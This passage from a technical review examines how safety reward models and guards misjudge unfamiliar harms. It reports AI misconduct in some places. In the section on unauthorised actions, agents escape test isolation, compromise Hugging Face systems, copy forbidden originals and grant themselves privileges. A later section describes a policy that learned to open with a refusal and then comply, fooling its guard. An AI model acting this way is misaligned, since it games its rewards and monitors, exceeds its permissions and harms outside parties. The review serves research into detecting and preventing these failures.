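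The different starting models don't easily explain this. OpenAI said in another post that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so a comparison with GPT-4o should show a larger improvement than one with the August model. The conversations in the two evaluations may have differed in difficulty, and clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI used its written descriptions of good and bad behaviour both to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated grader may reward the model for matching those descriptions in ways that matter less to a clinician.

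OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by about 65% on mental health and 80% on emotional reliance. These conversations are hard to count because they are rare. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

This rarity also makes it easy for a reward model to miss the subject. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 100,000 messages would therefore contain only about 30, so a developer who wants enough examples has to look for them deliberately. Yet OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show such signs, which would be 750,000 people at the April figure of 500 million users.

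A scorer may also need to see more than one message to recognise the danger. OpenAI later tested summaries of safety-relevant context across multiple conversations. It reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI says it used further training to improve the October model, but doesn't describe the reward. The August results could have arisen because the reward signals gave too high a score to answers that encouraged dependence, or because reinforcement learning included too few of these conversations. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two would call for different repairs.

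### DeepSeek-R1's safety reward model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described its safety scorer more concretely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an open reasoning model, first mainly on tasks with checkable answers and later on general requests as well.

They trained their safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers written by a language model, each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. Training was pointwise, like the second loss function in the introduction. A later description of the data instead mentions ranked responses, without explaining the difference. The safety reward model took both the policy's reasoning and its final answer as input, whereas the helpfulness reward model took only the final answer.

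The description of the reward model doesn't list the categories in the guidelines or give the number of examples for each, so an outsider can't tell whether copyright or emotional dependence was an unseen category. The 106,000 prompts could contain very few on either. The description also gives no accuracy figures for the reward model.

The way the team combined the rewards creates another possible gap. They assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness dataset (66,000 questions) or a safety dataset (12,000), and the policy's answer received only the matching reward. If the film question had been in the helpfulness set, the safety reward model would not have scored the answer, so a complete piracy guide could have earned a high reward even if that model could recognise piracy perfectly.

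The opposite error could occur if a harmless question were in the safety set. A useful answer would earn no reward for being useful, so a flat refusal could score just as well. Yuan and colleagues' formula avoids this by applying both scores to every safety-related answer. Guo and colleagues don't report either kind of error, so both are inferences from the design.

The team reports over-optimisation of the helpfulness reward model. During training, its reward rose while the policy's performance on programming problems fell. The team therefore used rewards from learned preference models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern using a gold reward model, but this case occurred during the development of a large, publicly available model. It doesn't show that the safety reward model failed in the same way.

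DeepSeek used a separate risk control system alongside R1. In its own evaluation, the company rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and found that adding the risk control system made it much safer.

### Rewards for unauthorised actions

The examples so far concern written answers, but a more recent incident involved actions, which the public harm taxonomies in the audit section didn't cover. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got around their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

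In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it reviewed training runs and found that models had earned positive rewards for going outside the intended limits of a task. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original program. It found a way to get the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. In another, an agent lacked a function it needed, so it gave itself extra system privileges to finish the task.

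OpenAI says that such rewards can reinforce this behaviour. In its review, it found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. The evidence comes from retrospective reviews of the models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI didn't train a comparison model without those rewards. It also attributes the incident to impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages between agents.

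Impossible tasks fit the policy-gradient theory particularly well. If a task can't be done within the rules and the grader checks only the result, every attempt that follows the rules scores 0. Only attempts that break the rules and produce the right result score above average, so training makes them more likely. Penalising the violation, or rewarding an agent for reporting that the task can't be done, would change this. The link to the theory is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't give the reward calculations for these cases.

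The examples also don't show what kind of scoring error occurred, only that the total reward was positive. A safety reward model may not have scored the actions at all, or its score may have been wrong or too weak to outweigh the reward for success. OpenAI now plans to use reward models for alignment more widely in reinforcement learning and to improve their coverage, so that alignment considerations "remain active across tasks, environments, and training stages". This suggests that coverage was incomplete.

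Labelling the missing examples won't be simple. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A user who wants a bug fixed may be glad that an agent checked the version history, but doing so is cheating in a test of whether the agent can find the fix by itself. The scorer therefore needs information about what the task permits as well as what the agent did.

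### What outsiders can conclude

Developers can observe problems that are too rare or too gradual for most laboratory tests to detect. A problem that affects 0.15% of users would appear, on average, in only one or two of 1,000 randomly chosen people. OpenAI's offline tests missed that the GPT-4o update was too sycophantic, but the company recognised the problem within two days of the full release.

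The cause is harder to find because the GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI's posts don't include results for a version trained without the user-rating signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Yuan and colleagues' matched pair is much better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns categories OpenAI already knew about.

The published cases also don't show how common such reward errors are. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had complained, and the attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside the company. A reward error with less visible effects could easily go unreported, and a developer might also not report that a reward model handled a new harm well.

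Outsiders could settle some of this if they had the reward models, but developers rarely publish the ones behind their main products. Even DeepSeek, which released R1 and smaller models based on it, did not mention the safety reward model in its release announcement. A developer could still publish useful measurements without releasing its reward model. OpenAI, for example, could score pairs of frank and flattering answers with its reward signals from before and after the April update, and report how often the flattering answer scored higher in each case.

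## Trials of remedies

Once a developer knows that its scorer misjudges some kind of harm, it can collect examples and retrain, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance. Getting reasonable scores before those examples exist is harder. Researchers have tried giving the scorer written safety rules, building the reward out of rules, passing doubtful answers to a stronger judge, and changing how the scorer learns. Their tests mostly used new rules or new datasets, which is a different challenge from scoring a harm category with no training examples.

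### Rules in the prompt

A guard model normally learns its definition of harm from labelled examples. Zheng and colleagues instead put the definition in the prompt of their guard, RSafe. The prompt lists harm categories, and RSafe reasons step by step about whether a text falls into any of them, then labels the text safe or unsafe. A developer can cover a new harm by adding it to the list, without retraining the model.

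The team built RSafe from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning on about 10,000 public examples. The guard made several attempts at each example, and each attempt earned a reward of

$$\rho = \alpha\cdot\text{format} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{accuracy}.$$

Format is 1 if the attempt gives its reasoning before its verdict, and accuracy is 1 if it also reaches the correct verdict. Attempts with above-average rewards became more likely. The reward does not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

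Reasoning and reinforcement learning both improved RSafe's F1 on a test of answers from XSTest. It was 37.4 without reinforcement learning, 47.4 without reasoning and 81.6 with both. WildGuard-7B, which uses neither, scored 93.0.

Researchers tested RSafe on unfamiliar harms using prompts from the WildGuardMix test set, which it had not trained on. RSafe scored an F1 of 77.2 with its own list of 18 categories, level with Llama Guard and well above ShieldGemma-9B's 48.2. It scored 82.3 when given the test set's own categories.

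The separate results for plain and adversarial prompts imply that, with the new list, RSafe caught about 565 of 749 harmful prompts, up from about 492. It also wrongly flagged about 61 of 940 harmless prompts, up from about 33.

But few of these harms were new to RSafe. Its training list included privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and unauthorised professional advice, so even the question about free Netflix shows fell within a category it had trained with. Zheng and colleagues give two examples of prompts with harms outside that list, a request for invented scenarios in which public figures deny climate change and a request for Superman's home address. Yet the list has entries for misinformation and privacy. The gain may therefore come largely from using category names that match the test's labels.

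The Superman example also shows how a rule can cause a false rejection. Superman is fictional, so the question puts nobody's privacy at risk. The test still labels it harmful because it asks for private information, and RSafe also labeled it harmful once its list included that category.

### A reward model that reads the rules

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, applied the same idea to a reward model. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model reads a conversation, its latest answer and a set of safety rules. Its score can be written as

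$$R = \log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})},$$

where the probabilities are those that the model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe". An answer that is equally likely to be either scores 0.

A model trained on one fixed set of rules could memorise them. To prevent this, the team kept real conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix but varied the rules paired with them. For each conversation, a language model invented one new category that the answer would violate and one that it would not. Training randomly dropped existing categories from the list and sometimes added the invented ones. An answer was labelled "unsafe" only if it violated a category then on the list.

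The team also created stricter and looser versions of the same category, and trained the model to give an answer a lower safety score under the stricter one. The language models used to write these versions sometimes made mistakes, so the team kept a pair only if it was 95% confident that the stricter version flagged more than 95% of what the looser one flagged.

The table shows F1 scores with and without these techniques. CoSApien contains rule sets for particular users, such as a game studio that allows bloody fights but not severed limbs. DynaBench tests a wide range of user-written rules on longer conversations.

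| Training | BeaverTails | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 89.8 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| Stricter and looser rules only | 91.0 | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Both techniques | 91.1 | 94.6 | 75.8 |

The invented categories added 13 points on CoSApien and almost nothing on BeaverTails, whose rules the model had already learned. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn to follow unfamiliar rules. Most of the CoSApien rules shown in the paper change what is allowed within a familiar category, such as violence or sexual content. A rule set for an Arab book publisher departs further from the usual taxonomies by prohibiting alcohol.

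The team then used the score to train policies from Mistral-7B, an open model with little safety training, under rule sets from CoSApien. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. They trained comparison policies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety scorer. Across the five settings reported for online reinforcement learning, policies trained with the new reward model were much more helpful on average (4.80 against 3.61) but less safe (0.81 against 0.90). Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to overcaution in the comparison policies. The policies trained with the new model scored higher in every setting on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, but a developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers might still choose the other scorer.

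### How far rule-following carries over

Other studies tested guards that read written rules, with mixed results. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained guards for AI agents on sets of 1 to 100 rules, including cases where the same action breaks one set of rules but not another. Its 4-billion-parameter guard was 89.3% accurate on the paper's own test but 71.8% on DynaBench. *UniGuard* (2026) added written rules to the training of a small guard, which raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on the benchmark that had supplied the rules but barely changed its scores on two others.

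The training method may affect how well a guard adapts. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests image guards under five versions of the safety rules. After ordinary fine-tuning on one extreme version, a guard classified everything as safe and scored 0% under the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalised better, which somewhat supports the training method behind RSafe.

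Guards don't always enforce the right rule even when they are given it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes tests in which agents could use software tools in ways that the rules prohibited. Without the rules, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 carried out prohibited actions in over 98% of the threatening scenarios. With them, the rate fell to about 14%, though someone had to write the rules first. General-purpose models acting as guards let through 10% to 17%, and a guard trained for the task let through about 8%, on both familiar and unfamiliar parts of the test.

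### When nobody has written the rule

In an experiment close to this situation, Jiang and colleagues took BeaverTails answers that violated exactly one category and scored them under three sets of rules. With the relevant rule in place, their reward model flagged 84.3% of the answers. It still flagged 71.8% when they deleted the rule, but only 13.5% when they replaced the rule with explicit permission.

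The middle figure shows that the reward model kept rejecting most of the harmful answers without a rule against them. But BeaverTails was also in its training data, so the model had been trained on many such answers labelled unsafe. An unseen harm would have neither a rule nor those labels.

The way Jiang and colleagues labelled their training data could make matters worse. They relabelled an answer "safe" if the only rule it broke had been dropped from the list during training. A model that learned these labels perfectly would pass every harm that nobody had listed. They treat the model's remaining tendency to flag such answers as a limitation, which makes sense if a developer removed the rule on purpose, but the tendency is useful protection if the developer forgot the rule.

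A model's ability to follow new rules helps only with harms the developer has thought of. A developer who has thought of emotional dependence, for example, can write a rule against it, and the model may then mark down an answer that encourages a lonely user to rely on a chatbot instead of friends. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit for RSafe, whose users have to identify and describe the harms that concern them.

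A broad rule against causing serious harm might cover some harms that other rules miss, but it could conflict with a more specific permission. In another test, Jiang and colleagues gave a reward model rules that both prohibited and permitted the same content. The permission usually prevailed, but the effect varied by category. The model flagged 95.6% of privacy violations under the prohibition alone but only 8.8% under the contradictory rules. For financial crime, the figures were 94.3% and 82.9%. The test rules contradicted each other directly, so the results might differ for a general rule with a specific exception.

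### Building the reward out of rules

Rules can also replace much of the human preference data. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* (2024) describes a method that the company says it had used since launching GPT-4. One motive was that human comparisons can go out of date when safety rules change. Annotators can also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one example from OpenAI's research, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to favour giving everyone the US number.

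The method breaks good behaviour down into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A fixed language model checks each statement. Developers also decide whether a request calls for a firm refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or full help, and write rules that rate answers as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type. The system learns how much weight to give these results from a small set of examples, then combines them with the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. In simplified form,

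$$r(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_j w_j f_j(x,y),$$

where $f_j$ is the result of check $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives the piracy guide 3 points and the library answer 2, and an answer loses 4 points for disallowed content. If the rules disallow help with piracy, the guide's score falls to −1 and the library answer wins. If the rules don't cover piracy and the checking model passes the guide, the guide wins 3 to 2. Once somebody notices the gap, a developer can add a rule without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

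The developer also has to assign each request to the right type. If it puts every question about free films in the type that calls for a firm refusal, the ideal answer becomes a short apology, and an answer that suggests the library can score lower even though it is safe and useful.

According to OpenAI, policies trained with these rewards were about as safe as those trained with human safety feedback, and refused fewer harmless requests. The announcement doesn't describe a test on harms that the rules left out. OpenAI has since changed what it considers an ideal answer, at least for GPT-5. That model's safe-completion training rewards safe help where the earlier rules called for an apology and refusal.

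### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger judge

A more recent approach replaces the specially trained safety reward model with an existing judge. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability in reply to a fixed question. The question is whether an answer "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", and it includes some examples. Because the question isn't limited to a closed list of categories, it at least covers unfamiliar harms.

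For harmful prompts, the basic reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is Jev's probability that the answer is harmful. If Jev's confidence, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, is below 93%, the system can send the answer to another judge. The team chose this threshold because Jev's verdicts at or above it were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples.

The cost model in the introduction gave the piracy guide an 18% probability of harm, or 82% confidence that it was safe, so this system would have sent the guide for a second opinion. At a 5% probability of harm, the confidence would have been 95%, and the guide would have passed without one.

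Before any training, the team tested Jev on human-labelled answers from the WildGuardMix test set. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced the share of harmful answers confidently passed to 1.9%, but the second judge would then have had to read 63% of all answers instead of 19%.

### What happened in training

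The team trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table gives final results for the Llama policies, with one figure for each of two training runs. GPT-4o-mini gave the second opinions. The last column shows how often another language model preferred a policy's answers to general instructions over the original model's.

| Safety reward on harmful prompts | Successful HarmBench attacks (%) | Refusals of harmless but alarming prompts (%) | Preferred to original model (%) |
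|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 4.0, 15.3 | 25.6, 15.7 | 22.7, 34.1 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 16.3, 16.7 | 9.0, 24.0 | 27.5, 33.9 |
| Jev's probability, with second opinions | 2.3, 9.7 | 49.7, 39.3 | 17.0, 26.2 |
| Jev's probability, plus a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.7, 3.3 | 42.8, 22.9 | 59.4, 53.2 |

Jev's probability made the policies much safer, and the added helpfulness reward kept quality on general instructions from falling. The second opinions did not clearly improve safety and led to many more false refusals. GPT-4o-mini's errors may be part of the reason, since it flagged 58% of the harmless answers as harmful in a sample that Jev was unsure about.

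The team also tested whether training pushed the policies towards harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. Qwen3Guard, which played no part in the reward, scored all the policies' answers during training. In one typical run with Jev's probability as the reward, harmful answers fell from 10.3% of replies to harmful prompts early in training to 3.0% later. Those that Jev confidently passed fell proportionally less, from 1.48% to 0.54%, so they made up a larger share of the remaining harmful answers. The rate of these confidently passed answers fell in all 11 runs that used this kind of reward, including those with Qwen policies, though in four runs the fall could have been due to chance.

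Replacing Jev's probability with a reward of 0 or 1 raised the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The training method compares eight answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing about safety from that prompt if all eight get the same reward. All eight rewards were the same for 92% of harmful prompts with the 0-or-1 reward and for 70% to 75% with the probability.

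The rise was also larger on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two runs, compared with just over 1 point on the rest. These prompts made up a tenth of the harmful training prompts, so an overall figure would have hidden most of the problem. However, the team looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant rise on health prompts.

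### A policy that learned to refuse and then comply

In another experiment, the team replaced Jev with WildGuard, the guard that added refusals had fooled most easily in earlier tests. By Qwen3Guard's labels, harmful answers almost disappeared, falling from 8.8% to 0.4% in one run. But by gpt-oss-120b's judgments, the amount of harm WildGuard confidently passed doubled, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

Most of the answers behind this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a developer who relied on it would have seen a nearly perfect result. The experiment suggests that a policy can learn to exploit the weakness without a researcher adding refusals by hand. The increase was significant in only one of two runs, and no humans checked these answers.

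### Errors that a second judge shares

Two people labelled 200 answers from near the end of two training runs to measure what a stronger judge could add. Lee, Moon and colleagues then gave the same answers to newer models, which had not been used in the training.

| Answers that people labelled harmful | Number | Caught by GPT-4o-mini | Caught by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev was uncertain | 9 | 7 | 8 |
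| Jev had confidently passed them | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also caught only one of the ten that Jev had confidently passed, the same one. If the stronger judge caught both groups at the same rate, a gap as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's would occur in only about one in a thousand samples.

The remedy fails for two reasons. The system sends only uncertain answers to the stronger judge, so confident errors never reach it. Even if the system sent every answer, the stronger judge would still accept most of those errors.

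Suppose the first judge flags 70 of 100 harmful answers, gives 20 an uncertain score, and confidently passes the other 10. A stronger judge that catches eight in nine of the uncertain answers brings the total caught to about 88. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, having the stronger judge check the last 10 as well would catch about 9 more. At the catch rate in the human-labelled sample, it would catch only 1.

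Other results also suggest that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed before training. If their errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 3. Lee, Moon and colleagues also cite Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, who found that smaller general-purpose judges repeated over 85% of the most confident errors of models like Jev.

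Some of the ten answers may not be harmful, in which case the judges were right and the final human label was wrong. The two annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and they never agreed that any of the ten was harmful.

The study did not remove a harm category from any judge's training, and Jev's training data are not public. But an unseen harm could easily produce such errors. If several developers leave the same harm out of their safety data, their judges may all rate it safe with high confidence, and adding another judge would then do little good. Human reviewers could find these errors, but reading answers at random would be slow. The team estimates that about 0.1% of the answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 1,000 of them to find one.

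### Keeping what the base model knows

Switching off refusal-related components repairs a finished guard, and limiting concentration in best-of-N reduces the effect of a scorer's errors without correcting them. A different training method might prevent some errors. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from a weakness in the usual way of building reward models. Developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a new part that produces a score. The new part starts with random weights, so early training can damage useful knowledge in the rest of the network.

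Yang and colleagues kept the original word-predicting part and trained both parts together. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where the first loss teaches the model to rank answers and the second makes it keep its ability to write text. In the simplest version, the second loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the preferred answer.

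If the base model already represents a piracy guide as similar to other wrongdoing, this training should preserve that similarity. The guide's score would still depend on comparisons from other categories.

The team trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a large collection of general preference data. It then measured their ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons from that collection and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

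| Reward model | Training comparisons | Same collection (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Average or minimum of three models | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Average or minimum of three models | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 |

The text loss helped most on the unfamiliar test, and a model trained with it on 40,000 comparisons beat the standard model trained on ten times as many. A reward model with a fully frozen base model scored only 68.6% on HHH-Alignment with the smaller dataset and 66.4% with the larger one. Training therefore needs to adapt the base model's knowledge as well as preserve it.

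These tests include some safety questions, since HHH-Alignment covers harmlessness. A 7-billion-parameter version also raised the average score on RewardBench, which has a safety section, from 76.3 to 79.5. But the scores on both benchmarks are averages over several subjects, and the team did not remove a harm category from the training data.

The team also reports less over-optimisation in best-of-N and reinforcement learning, measured with a "gold" reward model as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold model and the smaller reward models learned from the same preference dataset, so this test couldn't reveal errors on harms missing from that dataset.

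### Training against an opponent

The text loss grew out of an adversarial idea. Yang and colleagues began with the objective

$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\max_\pi J(\theta,\pi)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward that a policy $\pi$ can obtain, minus a KL penalty. The reward model has to rank the training pairs correctly while leaving an opposing policy as few ways as possible to collect high scores. Under certain assumptions, this leads to losses on generated text, which the team then simplified. Its experiments therefore didn't train a separate opponent.

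Adversarial training can also use a policy that searches for bad answers the reward model scores highly. Developers then add these answers to the training data as examples to reject. This search could uncover a harm that nobody had thought to list, because it uses the reward model's score instead of a harm taxonomy.

Deciding which high-scoring answers are bad is difficult because annotators who follow a fixed list may mark an unlisted harm as safe, as in the example of the lonely user. A developer could instead look for answers that two reward models score differently, but this would miss any harmful answer that both scored highly.
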